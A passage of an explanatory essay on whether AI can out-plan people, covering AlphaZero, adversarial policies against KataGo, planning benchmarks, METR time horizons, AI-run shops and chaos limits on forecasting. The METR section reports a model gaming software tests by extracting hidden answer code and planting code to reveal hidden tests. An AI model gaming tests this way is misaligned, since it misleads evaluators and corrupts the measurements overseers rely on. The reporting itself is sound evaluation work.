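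Four leading grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on 13 of the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. Results improved for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where it could cause trouble, and brought it back to the good square after the opponent pushed a pawn to drive it away. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king. In one line of play, AlphaZero could later give up its queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would have lost without the pawn move. The plan goes against what chess players learn, but its main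 idea can be explained in a few sentences.

The experiment was small and had no comparison group, so the grandmasters may have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier or because they had learned to expect strange moves. The teaching also didn't always work. The study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected it in a similar puzzle afterwards. And because the researchers chose concepts that a weaker program could learn, their results don't show how many of AlphaZero's other ideas people could grasp. Still, after a few examples, grandmasters in the study found some plans that none of them had found unaided. A board might learn to follow an AI's strategy in the same way, if it could see several worked cases before it had to approve one.

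### Strong players with strange weaknesses

A program that beats every champion can still make mistakes that a beginner would avoid. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level, yet amateurs could beat the attacker. It won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones, which KataGo failed to protect from capture. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several top programs.

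KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence, along with repeated rounds of attack and defence and a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood attackers newly trained against them. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring.

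More search helped only partly. KataGo plays at a superhuman level when it examines about 64 positions per move, but one of the new attackers still won 56 per cent of its games against a May 2024 version that examined 65,536. If a network's evaluations of a type of position are wrong enough, a search that relies on them can look many moves ahead and still evaluate the resulting positions incorrectly.

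Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practises only against itself rarely encounters odd play, so it may never learn to handle the positions that result. Niemeijer had 20 games to find a weakness in Ataraxos, but KataGo's attackers could practise against a copy for as long as their computing budget allowed. A company that relied on a widely sold AI strategist would face a similar danger, because its rivals could buy the same system and test it in private until they found a move it handled badly.

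## Language models and long plans

The fourth premise is that machines can learn long plans and keep to them. Ataraxos practised Stratego over millions of games, but an AI can't practise millions of price wars, so the premise depends mostly on language models, which learn about business and politics from text. These models now solve formal planning problems about as well as specialised programs, and they finish programming jobs that take people many hours. There is much less evidence that they can learn plans whose results take years to appear.

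### Whether language models can plan at all

In 2024 the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that no language model would ever be able to plan. One of his examples came from Microsoft researchers, who gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and told it to change one number on the left so that the total became 106. People solve this by imagining what each change would do to the total, and they see that 7 × 4 must become 7 × 6. GPT-4 got it wrong. Newport blamed the model's design, in which information passes through the network once, from input to output, so the network can't go back and try another possibility. He concluded that making the network larger or training it more would not help.

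That describes how a model produces one *token*, a word or part of a word. But the model takes each token it has written as input for the next, as a commenter pointed out under Newport's post. It can therefore write down a possible step, find a problem with it and try another. OpenAI trained o1, released in September 2024, to write out its working at length before answering. Models like this are called *reasoning models*.

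Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University made the more testable claim that language models mostly retrieve something close to a plan they have already seen, and that this isn't enough to solve new problems reliably. Their benchmark, PlanBench, includes 600 problems from Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks one at a time. It also includes a disguised version of the puzzle, with the actions and objects renamed. The rules are the same, so the disguise shouldn't matter to a program that reasons from them.

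Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, compared ten earlier models with o1-preview, an early version of o1.

| Problems | Best earlier model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 blocks, ordinary names | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| 3 to 5 blocks, disguised names | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| 3 to 5 blocks, random strings as names | about 0% | 37.3% |
| 6 to 20 blocks, ordinary names | not given | 23.6% |

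The earlier models fit Kambhampati's description well. GPT-4 solved only 10 per cent of the disguised problems even when the researchers told it what the new words meant. o1-preview's results are harder to explain by memory alone, since the model can't have seen the random strings before. But it still relied partly on familiar names, and it did poorly on plans of 20 steps or more. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports a similar drop in a puzzle about delivering packages, from 94 per cent with ordinary names to 52 per cent with disguised ones.

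Valmeekam and colleagues also gave o1-preview 100 problems with impossible goals. It correctly identified 27 as impossible and produced complete but unworkable plans for 54. That would be a serious fault in a strategic adviser, because sometimes the best advice is that no available plan will drive the rival out.

In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave newer models a harder test. They generated 360 new problems of eight kinds, such as running a lift, coordinating planetary rovers and making sandwiches for children with allergies. Each model had one attempt per problem and could not use other software, and a separate program checked every step of its plan. For comparison, they also ran LAMA, a strong *classical planner* (a program that uses formal rules to search for a sequence of actions). The table shows how many problems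 LAMA and each model solved.

| Planner | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |

Some of the models' correct plans had more than 500 steps. The models' performance varied by type of problem. GPT-5 solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners, while LAMA solved 15. On the 45 rover problems, LAMA did better, solving 34 to GPT-5's 14.

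In the 2026 revision of the study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems and the best classical planner solved 234. With disguised names, Gemini solved 231, about 6 per cent fewer, compared with a 26 per cent drop for GPT-5 a year earlier. The claim that language models can't plan is out of date for problems of this type.

These problems are much simpler than strategy in that there is only one agent, it can see everything, and the effect of every action is certain. Corrêa and colleagues also point out that the language models need vastly more computing power than LAMA, which ran on a single processor core. It would take less computing power to have the language model describe the problem in formal terms and pass it to a classical planner, as Valmeekam and colleagues suggest. But the hard part of planning for a price war is writing that description.

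### Looking ahead before writing

Some networks also look ahead within a single pass, before producing any output. Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero, without the program's search. In positions where the best line depended on a particular later move, they could read that move from the network's internal activity. When they interfered with the activity at that move's square, the network became much worse at choosing its current move. Cruz (2025) found that how far ahead this network looks varies a good deal between positions.

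Anthropic's researchers reported something similar in 2025, when they found that a language model writing rhyming couplets picked an ending for the second line and then wrote towards it. Before the model began that line, its internal activity represented possible last words, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led to a different rhyme. Newport had used poetry to show what language models couldn't do, citing the Microsoft researchers' request for a poem whose last line reversed its first. GPT-4 reversed the line, but the result made no sense.

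Look-ahead of this kind seems to be short. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of common words, each with a number, and asked them to add up the numbers for a sequence of those words. When the models had to answer at once, even the largest failed with more than about six words. Reasoning models, which wrote out their working, did far better. DeepSeek R1 could add more than 100 numbers, and GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Newport was therefore roughly right about what a network can do in one pass, but wrong to treat that as a language model's limit.

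Written reasoning can still be short-sighted, as the language models' shallow search in the four-in-a-row game showed.

### Why long tasks fail

A sound plan can also fail because of a slip in carrying it out. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before, and a single error ruins the plan. Then H steps all succeed with probability p<sup>H</sup>. The longest plan that succeeds with probability s therefore has

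H = ln s / ln p

steps. The table shows how quickly this grows as errors become rarer.

| Reliability of each step | Even odds of success | 80% chance of success | 99% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible plan ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that ordinary benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. If GPT-5's errors in their adding task were independent, its result would imply about one mistake in 10,000 steps. The last column is less encouraging, and it matters because a firm that stakes its future on a plan may want much better than even odds of success.

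An agent that corrects its errors can complete longer plans. Suppose an agent gets 99 per cent of steps right, but checks each one, catches nine errors in ten and redoes those steps. About one step in 1,000 then leaves an uncorrected error, so the agent has even odds of completing about 690 steps instead of 69. This works only if the agent can undo the mistake. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a program, but the coffee firm can't make its rival forget an announced price cut.

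In practice, errors aren't independent either. Sinha and colleagues ran their adding task over many turns, with one number per turn, and the models became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones they had written. The more of these answers were wrong, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100. A language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. Using larger models reduced the effect of a long record but not the effect of errors in it.

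The reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because they worked out each turn afresh. An agent managing a long price war would need to recover from its own bad entries in the same way. The adding task can't show whether it could do so, because the researchers supplied the plan and counted only runs without a mistake.

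In 2025, researchers at Apple argued in "The Illusion of Thinking" that reasoning models don't really reason, because they fail when a puzzle gets longer. Sinha and colleagues use their own results to reply that the models followed the right method for many steps and then slipped. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, takes at least 1,023 moves with ten discs. A player who knows the method and gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, but never checks for mistakes, would finish only 36 per cent of the time. The slips show a lack of endurance and are poor evidence about reasoning, although the plan claim requires both endurance and reasoning.

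### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of how much work a model can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this measure the time horizon and bases it on a comparison of models with people on more than a hundred software tasks. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success changes with the time a task takes people. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which that chance falls to one half.

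Most of the horizons below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Model | Year of release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours |
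| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, estimates that models' time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes, which fits the fact that small chances of failure add up over the many steps of a long task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024.

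The recent figures are very uncertain. Lee notes that METR's range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and few remained that could show where it would fail. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls any measurement above that length unreliable.

Cheating makes the figures even harder to interpret. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the model's estimated time horizon ranges from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats such cases. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

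METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents the new evidence. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

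Even a precise time horizon would be weak evidence of how well models can do most jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear standard of success, which a program can usually check. The people METR timed were new to each task, so someone who knew the project would often be faster. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. It found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

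A 50 per cent horizon can also hide the difference between random slips and failures that recur on every attempt. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If failure came only from random slips, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them. Some tasks evidently contain something that the model can't do, however many times it tries.

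Another METR measure comes closer to the plan claim because it takes into account what the AI and the person each spend. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes, and METR estimates that each further gain of 1 per cent costs about $2,500 in human work.

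Six AI models could spend up to $10,000 per attempt, starting from one of the contest's recent records. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The estimated expenditure horizons, the budgets above which people got more for their money than the models did, ranged from $0 to $3,300. The cost of the human work is very uncertain, and newer models might do better, but the result suggests that an agent that is good value for a short project can be poor value for a long one.

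### Long tasks and distant consequences

A time horizon measures how much work a task contains, so a horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that a model can predict what will happen 16 hours from now. Nor does it mean that the model works for that long, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault. A programmer doesn't have to foresee the tenth fault, because she can find it by running the program after she fixes the ninth.

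Planning a price war can take little work but a great deal of foresight. The coffee firm's board might decide in a two-hour meeting, so the decision would be a two-hour task by METR's measure, even though its planning horizon is three years. A model that could do a month's programming might still be no better than the board at judging whether the rival will leave the market.

The same model could be very useful once the price war had begun. It could check the rival's prices every day, keep the accounts and raise the price again as soon as the rival matched the cut. Keeping this up would prevent the failure in the earlier example, where an AI found the branched plan but took eight months to notice the rival's response.

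### Learning from results that come late

A model must also learn which long plans are good. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. Barak and Edelman argue that learning may get exponentially harder as the reward moves further away. The agent learns almost nothing from attempts that don't reach the reward. If each step has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, 35 per cent of attempts at a ten-step task reach the reward. With 50 steps the figure is 0.5 per cent, and with 100 steps it is about one attempt in 38,000.

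Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) reached a milder conclusion in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. They varied the horizon, H, in a simple task based on recognising handwritten digits, and found that the agent needed a + bH examples, where a and b don't depend on H. If a were 10,000 and b were 100, a horizon of 10 steps would need 11,000 examples and a horizon of 1,000 steps would need 110,000.

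The number of examples an agent needs plausibly grows in proportion to the number of steps when the agent regularly gets rewards but can't tell which action earned them. Each extra step adds random variation unrelated to the action in question, and the agent needs more examples to average it out. Barak and Edelman's exponential growth applies when almost every attempt fails, leaving hardly any rewards to average.

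Training can sometimes turn the exponential problem into the milder one. A language model has already learned from human writing before reinforcement learning begins, so it doesn't start with random actions. If that raises the reliability of each step from 90 to 99 per cent, 37 per cent of attempts at a 100-step task succeed. Trainers can also reward intermediate stages, as with the list of subtasks used to train Dreamer 4 to get a diamond, but then people have done part of the planning.

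These methods don't shorten the wait for a real result. Even by the milder estimate, an agent that needed 20,000 examples of three-year price wars would need 60,000 years of price wars. Newsroom America attributes the recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, and notes that the method is harder to use where success takes a long time to confirm.

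Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to keep training powerful systems on short tasks, even if customers use them for long ones. They doubt that experience on the job would make up for the lack of training on long tasks. By their estimate, a worker reads or hears about two million tokens a year, while a future AI might train on a trillion. The worker would need 500,000 years to take in that many (they write five million, but their figures give 500,000). Most of the system's abilities would thus be fixed before it started work.

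Short-horizon training may also fail to teach a system to accept a loss now for a gain later. A model that predicts text could make later words easier to predict by writing "blah" over and over. The first few would be bad predictions, but after ten or so, the next "blah" would be almost certain. Barak and Edelman note that GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training scored each prediction separately and never rewarded it for making later ones easier.

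Training on longer tasks could teach models to make early sacrifices for later gains within a task. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about the hidden tests. Hiding the code pays off only later, so it is a small plan, though an unwelcome one. METR adds that its prompts may affect how often models cheat. It is unclear whether a model that learns to make early sacrifices within one task would do the same when planning a company's next three years.

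Human writing lets language models learn about some long-term results without waiting for them. Business histories and biographies describe decisions alongside results that arrived decades later, so a model can process an account of a three-year price war in minutes. But these histories, like other records of what people did, often leave it unclear whether a strategy caused the success.

### AI agents running shops

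Researchers have also tested endurance by having language models run small businesses. In Vending-Bench, a simulation that Backlund and Petersson introduced in 2025, a model runs a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each task is easy, but the model has to keep doing all of them for a long time. The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some. A model might misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, then get stuck in a loop of irrelevant activity, from which it rarely recovered.

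These collapses weren't clearly connected to when the model's working memory filled up, so running out of memory probably didn't cause them. The tendency to repeat past errors may partly explain them. Sinha and colleagues also found this tendency in more realistic tests, including one in which models shop on a website.

In 2025, Anthropic tried the same thing with a real shop, a small one in its San Francisco office run by its model Claude. Claude was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold some goods below cost, staff talked it into discounts, and the shop lost money. In a second trial later that year, newer models with better business software made losses much less often, although customers could still talk them into bad deals.

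Running a small shop is a much easier test of foresight than fighting a price war. The agent sees sales figures every day, so it can correct a bad price the next morning, and it seldom has to lose money this year to earn more two years later. An agent that can't run the shop would probably lose the price war too, but running it profitably doesn't show that an agent can plan far ahead, because it may never have had to plan beyond the next delivery.

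## Prediction, chaos and control

The fifth premise is that extra foresight leads to better results. This is true only if distant consequences are predictable, and in some systems no forecaster can predict them. But planners can often do without long-range predictions, because they can correct a plan along the way or stick to the more predictable parts of the world. In business and politics, nobody knows how far ahead the best possible forecaster could predict.

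### How quickly forecasts fail

In a *chaotic* system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state with an error of δ, and after time t the error has grown to δe<sup>λt</sup>. The growth rate, λ, is the system's *Lyapunov exponent*. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of at most Δ, the forecast stops being useful after a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

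If Δ is the typical error from always predicting the system's long-run average, T is the *predictability horizon*, the time after which forecasts are no better than that average.

Better measurement extends the horizon only a little, because the horizon grows with the logarithm of precision. Measuring ten times more precisely adds ln 10/λ, or about 2.3/λ. If errors double every day, λ is 0.69 per day, so each tenfold gain in precision adds 3.3 days, whether the forecast previously reached three days ahead or thirty. Adding 30 days would take measurements about a billion times more precise.

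### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, applied this to a simplified game of pinball. Three discs, each with a radius of 2 centimetres, stand 5 centimetres apart in a triangle, and a ball bounces between them without friction. Two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance apart hit the curved edge of a disc at slightly different points, so they rebound in slightly different directions. By the time they reach the next disc, they are at least 2 × 5/2 = 5 times as far apart as before.

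After 12 bounces, the distance has increased by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million. An initial error the size of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres, more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disc. The table applies the formula with λ = ln 5 per bounce.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
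| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres (about an atom) | 11.9 |

Each thousandfold improvement in measuring the ball's starting position extends the forecast by about four bounces. Another such improvement would extend the last forecast to about 16 bounces, but quantum mechanics rules it out, because fixing the ball's position so precisely would make its velocity less certain. Extra intelligence doesn't help either, because the ball follows simple geometry and the forecaster lacks only information about where it started.

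Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, ask at which tasks a mind with unlimited computing power would still do little better than people. The task could be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, such as noughts and crosses, or so hard that no amount of intelligence makes anyone good at it. They argue that predicting a chaotic system far ahead is a task of the second kind.

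Intelligence may still help in predicting chaotic systems. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain on a given day next year can still estimate how much rain falls in a typical year. The long-run statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable, and a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. In more complicated systems, though, even the statistics can change unpredictably.

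Heninger and Johnson also think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which could make people harder for an AI to manipulate. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but it is unclear whether the whole brain amplifies tiny disturbances in the same way. Even if it does, the protection would be limited, because swindlers can deceive people without predicting their exact thoughts.

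### Skill without long-range prediction

Good pinball players, according to Heninger, catch the ball with the flippers, the levers at the bottom of the table, and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. They don't try to predict a dozen bounces, and they score mostly where the ball's path is predictable. Heninger sees this as a sign that chaos limits what a player can do.

Critics on the forum LessWrong saw it as a refutation. The highest possible score can't be inferred from the 12-bounce limit, because a player who can repeat the ramp shot reliably can keep scoring with it. Her score would be the same whether the limit were 6 bounces or 120. The critics are right about pinball, but only because the table has a ramp. A planner can avoid the chaotic parts of a problem only if it can gain enough from the predictable parts.

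A planner can also intervene more often. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after every bounce and always knew its position to within 0.1 millimetres. The error would grow to about 0.5 millimetres by the next bounce, and then she would measure and correct again. She could keep the ball between the discs for a thousand bounces without predicting more than one bounce ahead.

Engineers control unstable systems in much this way. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed adjustments can keep a chaotic system on a repeating path that it would otherwise leave. Some systems can be stabilized without measuring them. For example, a rigid pendulum will balance upside down if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough.

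Chaos can even reduce the force needed to control a system, because small pushes have large effects. Moving the pinball by a micrometre shifts it by about 1.6 centimetres six bounces later. But the player would have to know the ball's position to much better than a micrometre to choose the right push for a target that far ahead. She needs less precision if she corrects the ball's path frequently, but she has to keep intervening, because the ball soon escapes once she stops.

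The coffee firm uses this kind of control when it plans to put its price back up as soon as the rival matches the cut. But unlike a pinball, the rival can resist, because it is also watching the market and adjusting its own plans.

### Forecasts for a planner who can adapt

Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, use an economic model to work out how much long-range forecasts are worth to a planner who can adjust as events unfold. In an earlier draft (Millner and Heyen, 2018), the planner chooses a number in each period, such as a price, and loses more the further it is from the best value for that period. Changing the number also costs money, and one large change costs more than several small ones. In every period the planner receives new forecasts of the best value at every future date.

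The total loss in a period is

½(X − θ)² + ½α(X − X′)²,

where X is the planner's choice, θ is the best value, X′ is the previous choice and α sets the cost of changing. If α is zero, the planner needs to know only the best value for the current period. As α rises, she has more reason to prepare early.

Suppose the coffee firm sets its price every quarter and α is 3, which Millner and Heyen consider fairly large. Changing the price by a dollar then costs three times as much as being a dollar away from the best price for one quarter. Suppose also that the firm values a loss next quarter at 95 per cent of the same loss now. If it learns that the best price for next quarter alone will be $10 higher than expected, it should raise today's price by about $1.05. If it learns the same news about the tenth quarter from now instead, it should raise today's price by about half a cent.

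Millner and Heyen then ask how the planner would divide a fixed amount of forecast precision between near and distant dates. She would put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into forecasts more than ten periods ahead, even when changes are very expensive. This is because an event ten periods away will eventually be one period away, and the planner will then have a short-range forecast of it. Long-range forecasts can still look more valuable when considered separately, since the distant future is more uncertain and an early warning allows cheap, gradual changes.

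This result weakens the chaos argument, because a planner who can adapt may do well without predicting far ahead. It also weakens the case for superhuman foresight, because an AI that predicts twenty quarters ahead may gain little over an adaptable competitor that predicts four.

However, the model assumes that the planner can keep adjusting and that her choices don't affect what she is forecasting. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, gives the example of a farmer, who can't keep adjusting because she has to choose her crops at the start of the season. In a price war, a firm's choices affect what it is forecasting. Millner and Heyen accept that their results apply less to large organisations whose actions strongly affect the uncertainties they face. The value of long-range foresight is therefore an open question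 for large, hard-to-reverse decisions, the kind people most associate with strategy.

### How far ahead people can forecast the weather

Weather is the best-studied chaotic system that people routinely forecast. According to the AEA, five-day forecasts in 2021 were as accurate as one-day forecasts in 1980. But meteorologists have long believed that day-to-day forecasts can't be useful beyond about two weeks.

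The reason is a stronger form of chaos than the pinball's, which is the *butterfly effect* in its strict sense. In the formula for T, the horizon keeps growing as measurements improve, though slowly. In the atmosphere, smaller errors are thought to grow faster, because small eddies change more quickly than large storms, so each gain in precision would extend the forecast by less than the one before. If the first tenfold gain added four days, the second two days, the third one day, and each later gain half as much as the last, all the gains together could never add more than eight days.

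Estimates of the limit vary. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week figure to a 1966 report that extrapolated from an early computer model of the atmosphere. It cites a 2019 estimate that making measurements ten times better would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Other studies put the limit at 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them, and averaging many forecasts may extend the limit to about 23 days.

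Vonich and Hakim's own results seem to go much further. They used GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind trained on past weather. They started it from the recorded weather on a date in 2020, compared its forecast with what happened, and calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error. Repeating this many times cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent. The method worked for all 732 starting times tested. In a smaller set of longer runs, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33.

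Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the later weather to choose the starting state. According to Vonich and Hakim, the results prove only that such starting states exist, and finding them in advance remains an open problem. The changes to the starting states were about as large as typical errors in weather measurements, so the adjusted states could plausibly be closer to the truth.

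But the changes could also be compensating for faults in GraphCast. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, a different neural network. Pangu-Weather's error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. Some of that difference may come from converting the data between models, but much of GraphCast's improvement seems to be specific to that model.

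Vonich and Hakim (2026) support that interpretation in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They got similar improvements by adjusting GraphCast itself and leaving the starting state unchanged. They then adjusted both, but changed the starting state only when doing so also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The gap between the two models' improvements shrank from 64 to 10 per cent. This suggests that some of the corrections to the starting state were real, though it doesn't show that forecasts would still be skilful at a month under that restriction.

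AI weather models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that these models lack the butterfly effect. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports a similar fault in four models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing effect to training data that leave out small, fast changes. In a simple mathematical stand-in for the atmosphere, a network trained without the small-scale data had a Lyapunov exponent about eight times smaller than the true one. Anyone who used that network's exponent in the formula would overestimate the horizon about eightfold.

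Vonich and Hakim compared their forecasts with real weather, so they didn't make that mistake. They suggest instead that small disturbances may affect large weather systems less than meteorologists thought, but the question is unsettled.

Leaving out detail can also improve forecasts. Pangu-Weather has versions that predict different lengths of time at each step. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that forecasts from the version with 24-hour steps stayed useful for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. An AI that plans for a business might likewise predict next year's market better by ignoring most daily events.

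Claims about what is unpredictable can be badly wrong. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that learning to forecast the weather from past records alone would take about 10<sup>30</sup> years of data, but today's AI weather models were trained on about 40 years.

### Predicting how lives turn out

The best-known test of predicting social outcomes is the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. They gave 160 research teams data on thousands of American families, collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

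The best predictions explained only about a fifth of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about a twentieth of the variation in the other outcomes. Complex machine-learning methods did hardly better than a simple statistical model that used four facts about each family. If the predictions were poor because of a lack of skill at analysing data, at least one of the 160 teams might have been expected to do much better than the rest.

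Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions were so poor. They reported in 2024 that some important events had happened after the last survey, and that the surveys had missed or only roughly measured other things that mattered. They distinguished these gaps from learning errors, which arise when there are too few families to reveal the right patterns. A larger study could reduce the learning errors, and better questions could fill some of the gaps, but a survey at age nine cannot record later events, such as an accident at age twelve.

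None of this requires chaos in the mathematical sense, but it does show that the forecast claim can fail for lack of information, because the claim assumes that people and the AI have the same data. An AI with access to a family's messages and bank records might predict much more, but its advantage would then come from better information. The challenge also tested prediction without intervention. A tutor can improve a child's grades without forecasting them six years ahead, because she can see each month what the child finds difficult.

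### Where the gain from skill disappears

Barak and Edelman combine these ideas in a curve. Forecasting the near future takes little skill. As the horizon lengthens, forecasting takes more skill and data, so a better forecaster's advantage grows. Eventually the future becomes so uncertain that nobody can beat a simple rule of thumb, and the advantage disappears. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be most useful in a "sweet spot" before that point. They cite weather and economic forecasts as examples, and call their diagram a cartoon.

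A made-up example shows how the curve arises. Suppose the coffee firm wants to forecast its rival's monthly sales, and that using the long-run average as the forecast is typically off by 6,400 machines. A human team's estimate of current sales is off by 800 machines and an AI's by 100. Both errors double with each month of lead time until they reach 6,400.

| Months ahead | Human team's error | AI's error | AI's advantage |
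|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 100 | 700 |
| 1 | 1,600 | 200 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 400 | 2,800 |
| 3 | 6,400 | 800 | 5,600 |
| 4 | 6,400 | 1,600 | 4,800 |
| 5 | 6,400 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 6,400 | 0 |

The AI's advantage is greatest at three months, when the human team's forecasts become useless, and is gone by six months. Starting out eight times more accurate extends the AI's useful forecasts only three months beyond the team's.

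The main reply to Barak and Edelman comes from the same table. Their argument assumes that people are already near the end of the curve, and nobody has shown that they are in business or politics. A team whose forecasts fail after three months can't tell from that failure whether a better forecaster could predict further ahead. A meteorologist in 1980 might have mistaken how far ahead forecasts then reached for how far ahead the weather can be predicted. The end of the curve also varies by subject, as Tetlock's results on nuclear weapons and borders suggest.

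A commenter under Barak and Edelman's essay argued that an AI needs only one opportunity where far-sighted planning gives it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such opportunity exists. They claim only that such advantages are unlikely, so they don't need to show that. But the comment is a fair objection to using chaos as proof that AI can't out-plan people. The general argument doesn't give a value of λ for a price war, and without one a firm can't use the formula to work out whether the horizon is three months or ten years.

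### Which plans chaos defeats

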